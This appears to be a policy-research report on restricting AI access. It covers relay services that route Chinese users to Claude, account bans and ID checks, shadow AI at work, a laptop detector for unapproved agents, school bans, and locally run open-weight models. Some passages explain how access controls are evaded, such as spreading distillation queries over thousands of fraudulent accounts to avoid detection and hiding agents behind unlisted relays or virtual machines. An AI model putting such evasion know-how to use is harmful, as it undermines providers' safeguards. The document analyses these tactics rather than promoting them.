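The next check was in software on users' own machines. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained hidden code that could flag users who were in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. An Anthropic employee described it as an experiment, begun in March 2026, to prevent account abuse. A relay hides the customer's address from Anthropic, but a program on the customer's computer doesn't need that address. But many people object to hidden checks in software they have installed, and such checks can reach only users of the company's own program.

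In April 2026, Anthropic started asking some customers for a government photo ID and a live picture of themselves. The Information reported that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code that week and switched to OpenAI's programming tool over the weekend. He didn't know whether the new rule was the cause. OpenAI also excludes users in China, but it didn't ask for identification at the time.

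Qian reports that suppliers responded by looking for ways to pass the identity checks, in some cases by exploiting poor people in other countries. Identity checks can also establish only that a real person opened an account, not that the same person writes the prompts a relay sends through it.

Account bans are the most common form of enforcement, and Anthropic appears to use them more aggressively than its competitors. WIRED reports that Chinese users often say Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts without warning, even after they took precautions that usually work with ChatGPT. An Anthropic spokesperson told WIRED that the company uses a range of detection systems and also disrupts relay networks. Any system that treats a VPN or a foreign card as suspicious will sometimes catch people the company is willing to serve, such as a German customer who uses a VPN while travelling. Anthropic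 can accept more of these mistakes if customers can appeal, and identity checks could also give them a way to do so.

### Warnings from Washington and Beijing

The US government has concentrated on distillation. A White House memo of 23 April 2026 said Chinese organisations were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models on an industrial scale. In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly warned about the same practice. Qian argues that the April memo misunderstood the market by treating relays as tools a few laboratories had built for themselves. Students, academics, programmers and hobbyists also use them, and most aren't trying to train a competing model.

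Qian's account of the customers is convincing, but it doesn't refute the warnings, because a laboratory can buy access from the same relays as everyone else. Anthropic had reported in February that Chinese laboratories did this, and that one relay network mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks that involve AI, lists this mixing as a reason malicious use is hard to detect.

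China's Ministry of State Security published its own warning on 8 June 2026. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the ministry was worried about leaks, weak encryption, the sale of users' data and the unauthorised transfer of data abroad. The ministry described the market as a mix of legitimate and unreliable operators and advised developers to use authorised platforms.

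Relays are already illegal in China if they offer AI services to the public without registering them. The authorities could probably identify many operators and customers from payment records, because customers pay through domestic apps linked to their real names. Anthropic wants to stop the trade but, like other AI companies, can't see those payments. The Chinese government has less reason to act. Qian writes that it has little wish to cut its own developers off from the best American models, and that most small operators go unpunished, though larger ones run a greater risk.

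### Has enforcement changed prices or numbers?

No one has published consistent data on relay prices, relay traffic or the number of relays from before and after any of these measures. The available figures come from different months, cover different services and count different things.

Qian's discounts date from after Anthropic had introduced its ownership rule and announced its identity checks, so neither measure had ended cheap access by then. The audit from late 2025 found some unofficial services that charged the official price or more, including one charging about seven times the official rate for an older Google model. These findings don't show that prices later fell, because the services in the audit sold different models, mainly to researchers.

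The blogger gogoduck912 argued in mid-2026 that the relay market was gradually shrinking under pressure from lawyers, researchers and poor economics. Team Cymru found more than 10,000 relays in eight days that September, so the market was still large even if it had declined. There is no earlier scan to compare with that count, so even a loss of half the relays since the spring can't be ruled out.

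Demand also seems to have lasted. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 of these services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets it suspects are Chinese rose above normal in the days after American companies launched new models. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, acknowledges that it can't confirm the reason from its data. The data also excludes payments made through WeChat or Alipay.

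Qian also notes that Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026, and implies that some of this use came from China. Singapore is a rich country with many technology companies, so its residents may account for much of it. But if Qian is right, restrictions have moved some Chinese use into Singapore's statistics without ending it.

### Who is stopped?

Occasional users are the easiest to keep out, because few would find a relay and trust a stranger with their prompts when a free Chinese chatbot meets their needs. The account checks probably stop most of them, but no survey separates the effect of the checks from a preference for domestic chatbots.

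Programmers are much harder to stop because they gain more. Qian told WIRED that Chinese models were still six to nine months behind American ones and that the gap was obvious in programming. A programmer who uses a relay may also pay less than an American customer does, so the restriction may not raise the price of access as a tax would, which is how Roberts described the Great Firewall's effect on foreign information. The drawbacks are the loss of privacy, the risk of receiving a weaker model and interruptions when a relay closes. These are serious for someone working on confidential code, but a student with a hobby project may hardly care.

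Some large companies have found ways to use Claude, even though they have more to lose from breaking the rules. They sign contracts, employ lawyers and have foreign businesses that depend on American suppliers. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, which summarises a Financial Times report from mid-2026, says that Ant Financial gave its staff corporate accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore business. ByteDance did not provide access but let engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions.

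Anthropic can act against an arrangement like Ant's once it learns who owns the customer. Personal subscriptions are harder to act against because each one looks like an individual's purchase. A company can also decide that the risk is too great. The Decoder reports that Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code after the hidden check came to light. For confidential work, fear of being watched by the supplier may deter more companies than the supplier's refusal to serve them.

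The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic also accused organisations affiliated with Alibaba of a massive campaign of distillation, which involves collecting a model's answers. Laboratories that do this are the users Anthropic most wants to stop, and they have the money and skill to keep trying. The relay network in Anthropic's February report managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. If a laboratory spread a million questions evenly over that many accounts, each account would send only 50. No single account would look unusual, so Anthropic would have to find a pattern across thousands of them.

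Such patterns do exist, because questions written to train a model tend to resemble one another more than those of unrelated customers. Anthropic found the 20,000 accounts, so large campaigns can be detected. A laboratory that buys answers through a relay also risks training on the output of a cheaper model sold as Claude, so it would have to check what it received. These obstacles make answers more expensive to collect and may reduce their quality. But a campaign can still succeed if it gathers enough answers before it is noticed, because banning the accounts afterwards doesn't take those answers back.

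## Do workplace and school blocks stop people from using AI?

Unlike an AI company or a government, an employer controls the laptops its staff work on and can discipline staff who break its rules. Few of the staff who do are as determined as someone who buys access through a relay, and most just want to finish a report sooner. But nearly all of them carry a phone that the office network doesn't control.

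Using AI tools at work without the employer's approval is called shadow AI. The name comes from shadow IT, the use of any unapproved software, device or online service at work. Researchers had studied shadow IT for about two decades before ChatGPT appeared.

### Unapproved technology before AI

Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 studies published between 2000 and 2018. The most common explanations for why people use unapproved tools were official systems that didn't do what they needed and IT departments that didn't understand their work, each discussed in 41% of the studies. Slow IT departments came up in 21%. These percentages show how often researchers discussed a cause, not how many employees it affected. More than half of the studies relied on case interviews and only five were experiments,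 so the review offers better evidence on why people turn to unapproved tools than on what stops them.

*Understanding Shadow IT usage intention*, a survey of people recruited mainly through LinkedIn, found that people were more inclined to use shadow IT if they expected it to be useful and easy to use, and if people around them approved. Chatbots meet all three conditions, since they are free to try, need no installation and are popular with colleagues.

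Some people don't know they are breaking a rule. In one study reviewed by Klotz and colleagues, 80% of the employees who violated IT standards were unaware of it. A block can work on these people if the blocked page explains the rule. People also disagree about the security risk. In another study from the review, all ten IT managers interviewed raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about them.

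### Punishment and better official tools

The threat of punishment has a surprisingly poor record as a deterrent. For *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020) surveyed 615 employees of one multinational company in 48 countries. Each employee read a short story about someone breaking a security rule, for example by sharing a password, and said how likely they would be to do the same. They also said how likely and how severe the punishment would be, and the researchers multiplied the two answers. The product is much the same as p × S in the earlier decision rule for getting round a national block.

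It had no significant effect on what people said they would do. The belief that breaking the rule was morally wrong had the largest effect, with a standardised coefficient of −0.47. Readiness to make excuses raised the intention to break the rule (0.20), and expected shame lowered it slightly (−0.12). Disapproval from others affected only people who valued the group highly.

These answers came from the roughly 12% of staff who responded, and they were about imaginary situations, none of which involved AI. Results also differ between countries. *Shadow IT Behavior of Financial Executives in Germany and Italy* tested how the severity of sanctions affected executives' decisions to use shadow IT. The Italians behaved as the researchers predicted, but among the Germans a culture of self-service outweighed even a strong policy.

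The weak results for punishment suggest that an employer who only writes a rule against AI use and threatens to enforce it may see little change. These results don't show that network blocks fail, because a block works by making AI tools harder to reach rather than by threatening punishment.

Evidence is mixed on whether better official tools reduce shadow IT. Klotz and colleagues cite several studies in which meeting the needs behind shadow IT could reduce it. But one study in their review found that people who used shadow systems rated the official system just as useful as non-users did. That study concluded that improving the official system would probably not end the unofficial use, since some people had found something they preferred.

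### Why the surveys of shadow AI disagree

Canale and Soulis report that 44% of employees in a 2025 global survey admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and that 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG ran the survey, which covered about 48,000 people. Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 2024 and found that 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work, and that 78% of those users brought their own tools.

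Other figures come from companies that sell software to employers. Unapproved AI tools had been used by 27% of respondents in a 1Password survey and 49% in a BlackFog survey. PagerDuty found that 66% had used tools they thought were not permitted.

| Survey | What it counted | Result | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Use of AI that broke the employer's policies | 44% | Research; consulting |
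| Microsoft and LinkedIn | AI users who brought their own tools | 78% | AI assistants, among much else |
| 1Password | Use of unapproved AI tools | 27% | Password and access management |
| BlackFog | Use of unapproved AI tools | 49% | Preventing data leaks |
| PagerDuty | Use of tools the person thought were not permitted | 66% | Managing IT incidents |

Much of the range in survey results could come from differences in the questions. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, of whom 600 use AI. Of these, 300 use an unapproved tool, 150 know that the tool is forbidden, and 30 have bypassed a network block to reach it. A survey could accurately report that 50% of the firm's AI users use unapproved tools, that 30% of all staff do, or that 15% of all staff knowingly break the rules, though only 3% have bypassed a block.

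The Microsoft figure covers only AI users, and is equivalent to about 59% of all the knowledge workers surveyed (0.75 × 0.78). Bringing your own tool also doesn't necessarily break a rule, because some employers allow it and others have never said. Among the breached organisations that IBM studied in 2025, only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. A survey of "unapproved" tool use will count many people whose employer has no list of approved tools.

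The sponsors don't all have the same interests, though each of the software companies benefits when employers worry about the problem. The figures aren't unusually high. A survey from before chatbots, cited by Klotz and colleagues, found that 80% of employees used software their IT department hadn't approved.

None of the five surveys measures how many people got past a network block. They mostly describe workplaces where AI tools were easy to reach. Someone who pastes a contract into a chatbot on an unrestricted office laptop has broken a policy without getting past a block. The surveys therefore don't show that blocking fails, although they are often cited as proof that it does.

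### The closest thing to a comparison

To measure a block's effect, researchers would need to compare total AI use, including use on phones and at home, between firms that block AI and similar firms that don't. Following the same firm before and after a block would also help. No study of either kind is good enough to settle the question.

The nearest evidence is a late 2024 survey of about 25,000 workers in Denmark, reported in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). It covered 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, such as law, teaching, accounting and software development. About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, 21% said it allowed them, and 6% said it had banned them. Among otherwise similar workers in the same occupation, use was about a third of the usual rate where employers had banned chatbots.

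That is a large difference. Where employers didn't encourage chatbots, 47% of workers had used one for work. If that is the right baseline, about 16% of workers under a ban had done so. The survey relied on workers' own reports, not network logs, so it could also capture use on a phone or at home. An earlier paper from the same project, based on 18,000 workers, reported that employer restrictions often kept people from using ChatGPT.

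The comparison doesn't isolate what a block adds, because the survey asked about rules rather than technology, and a firm can ban chatbots without blocking them. Firms that ban chatbots may also have more confidential work, and their staff might have used chatbots less even without a ban. The researchers' results on employers' policies held up when they accounted for the firm's age, size and productivity, and for the worker's tasks, but such checks can't rule out unmeasured differences.

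Workers may also have been less willing to admit using chatbots when their employer had forbidden it. If 32% of workers under a ban used chatbots but half of them denied it, the survey would show 16% and overstate the ban's effect. In the global survey, 61% had avoided revealing their AI use, which suggests that this is a real risk, although the Danish workers were answering researchers, not their managers.

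The Australian evidence is less precise but more directly about blocks. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed senior staff at 27 organisations that run communications, energy and water services (*From Frontier to Shadow AI*, 2026). Interviewees at 26 of them described shadow AI as common, and one estimated that it involved 80% or 90% of staff. The only organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked all unapproved AI tools soon after ChatGPT became popular.

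One organisation is weak evidence, especially when all we know is that its managers hadn't noticed any shadow AI, and a thorough block on the office network removes the easiest way to notice it. But the timing may well have mattered. At another organisation, people were already using ChatGPT when the rules arrived and kept using it, which an interviewee blamed on "inertia". Habit also seems to have kept many people on Instagram after China blocked it.

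### Do approved tools replace unapproved ones?

Many of the Australian organisations relied mainly on buying an approved assistant, usually Microsoft's Copilot, for staff to use instead of public tools, which some then blocked. Several interviewees thought this reduced the risk. But Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues report that staff kept using public tools as well, particularly where they found the approved one less capable or harder to get.

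The global survey supports the same conclusion. Of the employees who used AI for work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided. These figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked at the same Danish workers again and separated out what each employer had done.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot for work |
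|---|---|
| No encouragement, tool or training | 41% |
| Provided a chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Chatbot use is higher where employers provide one, but encouragement is associated with a larger increase than provision is. The figures cover every chatbot a worker had used, so they don't show whether people gave up the unapproved ones. If a workplace of 100 people moved from the first row to the second, the number of users would rise from 41 to 57. Unapproved use would fall by more than half if only 15 of the original 41 users kept using their own accounts, but it wouldn't fall at all if all 41 did.

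An employer could test how an approved tool affects the use of unapproved ones by giving it to randomly chosen teams first and asking everyone, anonymously, what else they use. Researchers have already run a randomised trial of Copilot, and Humlum and Vestergaard cite its finding that the firm people worked for strongly influenced whether they took up the offer.

### What the office gateway misses

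Personal devices are the most obvious gap. One of the Australian interviewees said everybody has Google's chatbot on their phone, and another said staff can photograph a screen. Remote work widens the gap, because a home computer may never connect to the office network. An employer can route a managed laptop's traffic through its gateway from any location, but it can't do that with a family computer.

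AI inside approved software is harder to deal with because employees may not be trying to get around a block. Interviewees told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that suppliers switched on AI features in products the organisation already had, sometimes disclosing this only in the small print. One worried that an assistant could combine documents an employee was allowed to read and work out a colleague's salary. As with other built-in AI, the remedy is in the supplier's settings and contract rather than a network block.

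Agents on developers' machines are a newer problem. An agent is a program in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with software tools and uses the result to choose the next one. It may call a model hundreds of times a day without anyone opening a chatbot's website. One security company examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server, a program that connects a model to tools or data. Canale and Soulis report that some of these servers were missing from the employers' central inventories.

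The people interviewed in Australia said they had seen no unapproved agents. Their organisations may have had none, since water and power companies are cautious and employ fewer programmers than a software firm. But senior staff are unlikely to know about every script on a developer's laptop, and some interviewees said administrators could install anything they liked.

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could also multiply, because an agent can write scripts and automations that nobody approved, and some of these call a model themselves. Their model for the number of unapproved items next month is

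next month = (1 − δ + σφ) × X + ρ × A

where X is the number now, δ is the share the organisation finds or people abandon each month, φ is the share of items that are agents, σ is how many new items each of those creates in a month, A is the number of people using unapproved agents, and ρ is how many items each of them creates.

If σφ is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, the stock grows by 5% a month even if nobody adds to it by hand. If the organisation raises δ to 0.15 and each user creates half an item a month, the total levels off at ten items per employee once everyone uses agents (0.5 ÷ 0.05). The model gives a reason to find agents early, but it is not a forecast. The numbers are only illustrations, and no one has measured σ.

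### Looking for agents on the laptop itself

Software on a managed device can see things the gateway can't, including which program opened a connection. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows laptops and tested it in November 2026. They first sorted agents and related software into nine classes:

- coding agents that run from a command line
- desktop agents
- programming editors built around AI
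- assistants added to ordinary editors
- software that runs models locally
- browsers and browser extensions with agents
- frameworks for building agents
- home-made agents
- supporting software, such as MCP servers

They then listed six places where traces can appear: the program's identity, its current activity, its network connections, installation records, settings, and the history of what has run. Anthropic's Claude Code left traces in all six on the test machine. A short home-made script that did similar things left traces in only two, through its connection to an AI service and the commands it ran. An inventory of installed software would find Claude Code but miss the script.

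Looking for suspicious behaviour doesn't solve this, because a harmless program can behave the same way. A script that contacts a website and runs commands might be an agent getting instructions from a model, or it might be fetching software updates. Canale and Soulis call the harmless version a "behavioural twin". Their detector therefore tries to identify the AI service as well as the behaviour.

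The researchers tested the detector on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs, three of which behaved like the agents. The agents contacted AI services and ran harmless commands, but they used invalid keys, so no model answered. The researchers ran the test five times with an ordinary user's permissions and compared the detector with three simpler methods. The table counts a program as flagged if a method flagged it in most of the runs.

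| Method | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of common script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| The new detector | 12 | 0 |

The perfect score overstates how reliable the detector is. With so few agents tested, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. The detector found two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and the researchers had used some of the test cases to correct earlier versions. With an administrator's permissions, it found 11 of the 12 agents. In the tests, it scanned within seconds of each agent starting, but in normal use it would scan once an hour.

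To see how much timing mattered, the researchers scanned an agent that connected only intermittently. The detector found it in 15 of 40 scans (38%). If that rate held and scans were hourly and independent, an agent that worked through an eight-hour day would have about a 98% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.62⁸). An agent that ran for five seconds at a random time would have at most about a 0.14% chance, because a scan is unlikely to happen in those five seconds.

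The detector missed an agent that used an unlisted relay, one that had finished before the scan, and one running inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer within the laptop). Canale and Soulis accept that it can't catch a determined user with administrator rights. They designed it for people who aren't hiding anything, and those people probably account for most shadow AI.

The two views fill some of each other's gaps, as the comparison below shows.

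| Type of use | Office gateway | Detector on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot website in a browser | Sees the site, and the text with TLS inspection | Ignores it by design |
| Script that calls a known AI service | Sees the service but not the program | Can identify both |
| Script that uses an unlisted relay | Sees an unfamiliar site | May miss it |
| Agent that runs entirely in the cloud | May see the user visit the service | Sees nothing |
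| AI inside an approved online product | Sees the supplier only | Sees nothing of the model |
| Personal phone on mobile data | Sees nothing | Sees nothing |

The last row matters most for chatbots, because an employee who wants help with an email needs only a phone. An agent that edits a company's code usually has to run where the code is, so checks on the laptop are more useful against agents.

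### School blocks

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on its school networks and devices in January 2023, saying it was worried about pupils' learning and about the safety and accuracy of the answers. Individual schools could ask for access. In May, schools chancellor David Banks reversed the policy and wrote that the early fear had obscured how the technology could help pupils and teachers.

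The episode provides almost no evidence on whether the block worked. No one appears to have published a count of how many pupils used ChatGPT before, during and after it. The block never covered phones on mobile data or computers at home, where pupils do most of their homework. The department gave educational reasons for the reversal, so the reversal doesn't show that the block failed technically.

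The better evidence is about bans rather than blocks. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2024 study of Norwegian undergraduates by Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, in which men used ChatGPT more than women. In an experiment with hypothetical situations, the gap arose largely because men would keep using ChatGPT when it was banned. Similarly, among the Danish workers, about 80% of the usual 12-point gap between men and women remained under employers' bans, even though overall use was much lower.

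If chatbots improve marks, a ban that some students ignore is unfair to those who obey it. A school can avoid this by grading only work done under exam conditions, but that leaves less time for longer essays and projects.

In the late-2024 Danish survey, about 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot said that AI had given them new work, according to Humlum and Vestergaard. Most of this work was monitoring and responding to pupils' AI use. A block on school computers would do little to reduce it when pupils do their homework on laptops at home.

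A school block makes more sense during lessons. If pupils have put their phones away and are working on school laptops, blocking chatbots removes the easiest distraction or shortcut, and the teacher can watch for others. Researchers could test this by comparing similar classes with and without the block.

### Should an employer block or monitor?

Supporters of blocking can point to leaks such as Samsung's. The Australian interviewees also described uploads of engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory documents. In one case, code containing personal information caused a privacy breach. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that these incidents were mostly well-intentioned mistakes. A block is good at preventing such mistakes, because someone who doesn't realise that a document is confidential is unlikely to set up a tunnel to upload it.

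Blocking also helps an organisation show that it enforced its rules. For example, all the Australian organisations blocked DeepSeek after government advice. A record of refused connections is useful to a company that has to answer to a regulator or a client, even if a few people got round the block.

Many of the people interviewed nevertheless preferred monitoring. They feared that a block would push people onto personal devices, where, as one put it, "we can't see it at all". Canale and Soulis make a similar argument for showing employees a notice instead of blocking the tool. This is a plausible prediction by people who run such systems, but nobody has measured how much use moves to phones after a block and how much stops.

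The choice depends partly on how much use would remain. Suppose that a block reduces the number of users to a share k of what it was, and that each remaining user is h times as likely to leak something as before. If the employer leaves the tools open, its monitoring stops a share c of the leaks. Blocking then lets fewer leaks through when

k × h < 1 − c

If the Danish ratio of one third applied and hidden use were no riskier than open use, monitoring would have to stop more than two thirds of leaks to do better than a block. If hidden use were twice as risky, monitoring would have to stop more than one third. Hidden use could be riskier, because personal accounts lack the protections in a company's contract, or safer, because a photo of a screen usually contains less information than an uploaded file.

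Monitoring can catch a lot, but there are no reliable figures for c. One Australian organisation's system for detecting data leaks raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, but we can't tell from that count how many were real leaks or how many leaks the system missed. Another interviewee said that such systems worked only "to some extent". An employer that only logs uploads and follows up later has a c close to zero, because the document has already left.

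A block also takes away whatever staff gained from the tools. In late 2024, Danish chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. AI tools have become much more capable since then, so staff probably lose more from a block now, especially programmers.

The average can also obscure the effect on people who depend on the tools. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. Many used AI to do work that other tools made difficult for them, and it let them rely less on sighted colleagues. But they were more exposed to its mistakes. Some couldn't use it because of their employer's policy. Employers can make exceptions, but staff may have to disclose a disability to get one.

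Monitoring reduces staff privacy. An employer that uses TLS inspection may read an employee's question about an illness or a dispute with a manager. A detector that records only the names of tools is much less intrusive, but Canale and Soulis point out that hourly records build up into a timeline of when each person works with an agent, so it matters how long the employer keeps them and who can see them.

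European law limits both methods. Under the EU's data protection rules, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring and may collect only the data its purpose requires. Consent is rarely a valid basis at work, because an employee can't easily refuse. In France, employers must tell staff about monitoring in advance, and those with at least 50 employees must consult the works council. The French data protection authority also expects employers to check whether something less intrusive would work. An employer that only wants to keep staff off a few public chatbots would find it hard to justify reading everyone's prompts, because it could block those sites by name without decrypting anything.

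## What can a network control when the model runs on the user's own machine?

A network operator can block or inspect a chatbot because every question and answer has to cross the network. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. That file has to cross the network only once. After that, the model can run on the user's own machine without an internet connection.

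A program on the user's computer loads the model file and takes requests from other software on the same machine. Canale and Soulis note that users can switch most AI agents from a hosted model to a local one by changing a single setting. A programmer can therefore keep the same tools while the traffic to the AI company disappears from the employer's logs. The office gateway can't detect the local model, though software on the computer may still do so.

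### One download

The size of the file depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Many people download a version compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, which needs much less memory but is slightly less accurate. At that compression, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes (GB), less than many video games. The largest models are far bigger. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026).

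| Parameters | Size at 4 bits | Download at 100 megabits a second | What can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 5 minutes | An ordinary office laptop |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | 20 minutes | One graphics card with 24 GB of memory |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 11 hours | A server with many graphics chips |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 31 hours | A larger server, or several |

The file size alone doesn't show whether a model will fit, because the computer also needs memory for the conversation. *How much VRAM do you need for a local LLM?* (Popular AI, 2026) recommends 24 GB of graphics memory for models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, and 32 GB for people who work with long documents.

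People who can't afford a server can pay hosting companies to run the largest open models for them. Blocking Moonshot's own website doesn't affect these companies. But their customers' prompts still cross the network, so its operator can block each hosting company by name, like any other AI service.

### What runs at home and at the office?

Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released on 14 August 2026, is one of the strongest models for a single consumer graphics card. According to Popular AI's *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (2026), the model runs at 4 bits on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB gaming card from 2020, and is capable enough for serious work with agents. It accepts images and video as well as text, and its licence allows commercial use.

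In *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090*, Bartlett (2026) ran a larger model, Nvidia's 74-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, on the same card. It wrote about 90 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads, and still wrote 82 a second with 100,000 tokens already in the conversation. At 4 bits per parameter, the file would be 37 GB, too large for the card's memory, so this version must store many parameters in fewer bits or keep some outside the card.

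Heavier compression can reduce accuracy. Bartlett's *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field* (2026) describes a 7.2 GB version of the Qwen model that fits on a 12 GB graphics card, a type that sells second-hand for about $300. This version ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version, but on one test it got 12 of 47 items right, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version. The entire loss was in one part of the task. These are a hobbyist's tests on one machine, so they are only a rough guide.

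Most office laptops have no separate graphics card. The model has to share ordinary memory, often 16 GB, with the operating system and everything else the employee has open, which leaves room for about 8 billion parameters. Speed depends mainly on how fast the computer can read its memory, because it has to read the parameters again for each token it writes:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the parameters

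A recent laptop typically reads memory at 90 GB a second, which limits a 4 GB model to about 22 tokens a second and a 15 GB model to six. The RTX 3090 reads 936 GB a second, so it could run the 15 GB model at up to about 62 tokens a second. Some models exceed these limits by using only part of their parameters for each token, as Nemotron presumably does.

A small model on an office laptop can usually summarise a document or reword an email, which is much of what staff want from a chatbot. Once the model is on the laptop, the employer can't stop this at the network gateway, but it can decide who may install software.

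### How far behind are open models?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months.

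Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had come out five months earlier. Single scores are uncertain, though. The plausible range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, overlaps with the range for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 155 to 166. The average over several models is more reliable.

A four-month lag doesn't mean that open models will reach today's best hosted models in four months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measures the lag as

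lag = D − T

where D is the date the open model came out and T is the date a closed model first scored at least as well. The best closed model on date D doesn't enter the formula, however good it is. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a model that OpenAI had released only 3.4 months earlier. But it scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60. Epoch's figures raise the same problem, because OpenAI took more than eight months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

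Kimi K3 came closer in July 2026. It scored 57 on the same index, tying with GPT-5.5 for third place behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot had only announced plans to publish the weights at that point, but by August Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) were counting it as an open model in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They argue that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work. Companies that host their own models have released stronger ones since July, so the ranking is already out of date.

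The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for a test that uses photos of half-built furniture.

These figures are for the best open models of any size, and the strongest of those need a server. For models that fit on one top gaming card, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that they matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. Epoch doesn't appear to have updated the estimate since. If it still holds, a home computer with such a card can, in December 2026, run a model about as good as the best hosted model from some time between December 2025 and June 2026.

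### Can anyone stop the download?

Most people get open models from Hugging Face, a public repository, so an employer or a state can block their main source by its domain name. China has done so since 2023. Unofficial mirrors, or copies of the site, soon appeared inside the country, and Alibaba runs a large repository there. Chinese companies also publish many of the best open models, so developers in China lost little by the block. The block can't have been meant to keep models that run locally out of the country, since the government allows them to circulate there.

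A government that did want to keep them out would find that harder than blocking a hosted chatbot. A chatbot's user has to get past the block for every conversation, but a model has to get into the country only once, and people there can then copy it from one another. If a filter stops 99% of download attempts and 500 people each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

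Peer-to-peer sharing makes the copying harder to stop. Each person who downloads a file this way also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to block. In early 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted it publicly as a peer-to-peer download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded the model and kept sharing it.

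People can also share models offline. A cheap memory stick can hold a 15 GB model, and a pocket-sized drive can hold one with a trillion parameters. In Cuba, where home internet is scarce, people have for years passed round a weekly collection of films, software and websites on hard drives. The collection is about a terabyte, enough space for two models with a trillion parameters each.

Once people have copies of a model, its developer can't recall them or switch them off, because the model can run without contacting the developer. Deleting the file from a repository only stops new downloads from that site. A local model would have kept working throughout Iran's shutdowns in 2026, when almost no tunnels did, and people could have shared copies over the domestic network.

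An employer has better options because it controls the laptops. It can block unapproved software, portable drives and the main model repositories. This stops most staff from running a model on a work laptop, but has no effect on computers they own.

### What limits local use?

Good hardware for running models locally is expensive, and a shortage of memory chips has raised prices further. In 226 eBay sales in late October and early November 2026, Bartlett found a median price of $1,580 for a used RTX 3090, up from $1,499 in mid-October. That would pay for 47 years of a commercial proxy in China at a typical price of $2.80 a month. Someone who wants a foreign chatbot and can get an account will therefore rarely find a local model cheaper. A local model makes more sense for people who already own a gaming computer, want privacy, or can't rely on their connection.

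The largest models are too expensive for nearly everyone to run locally. Holding 500 GB would take 21 of those cards, which would cost about $33,000 in total, not including the computers to put them in.

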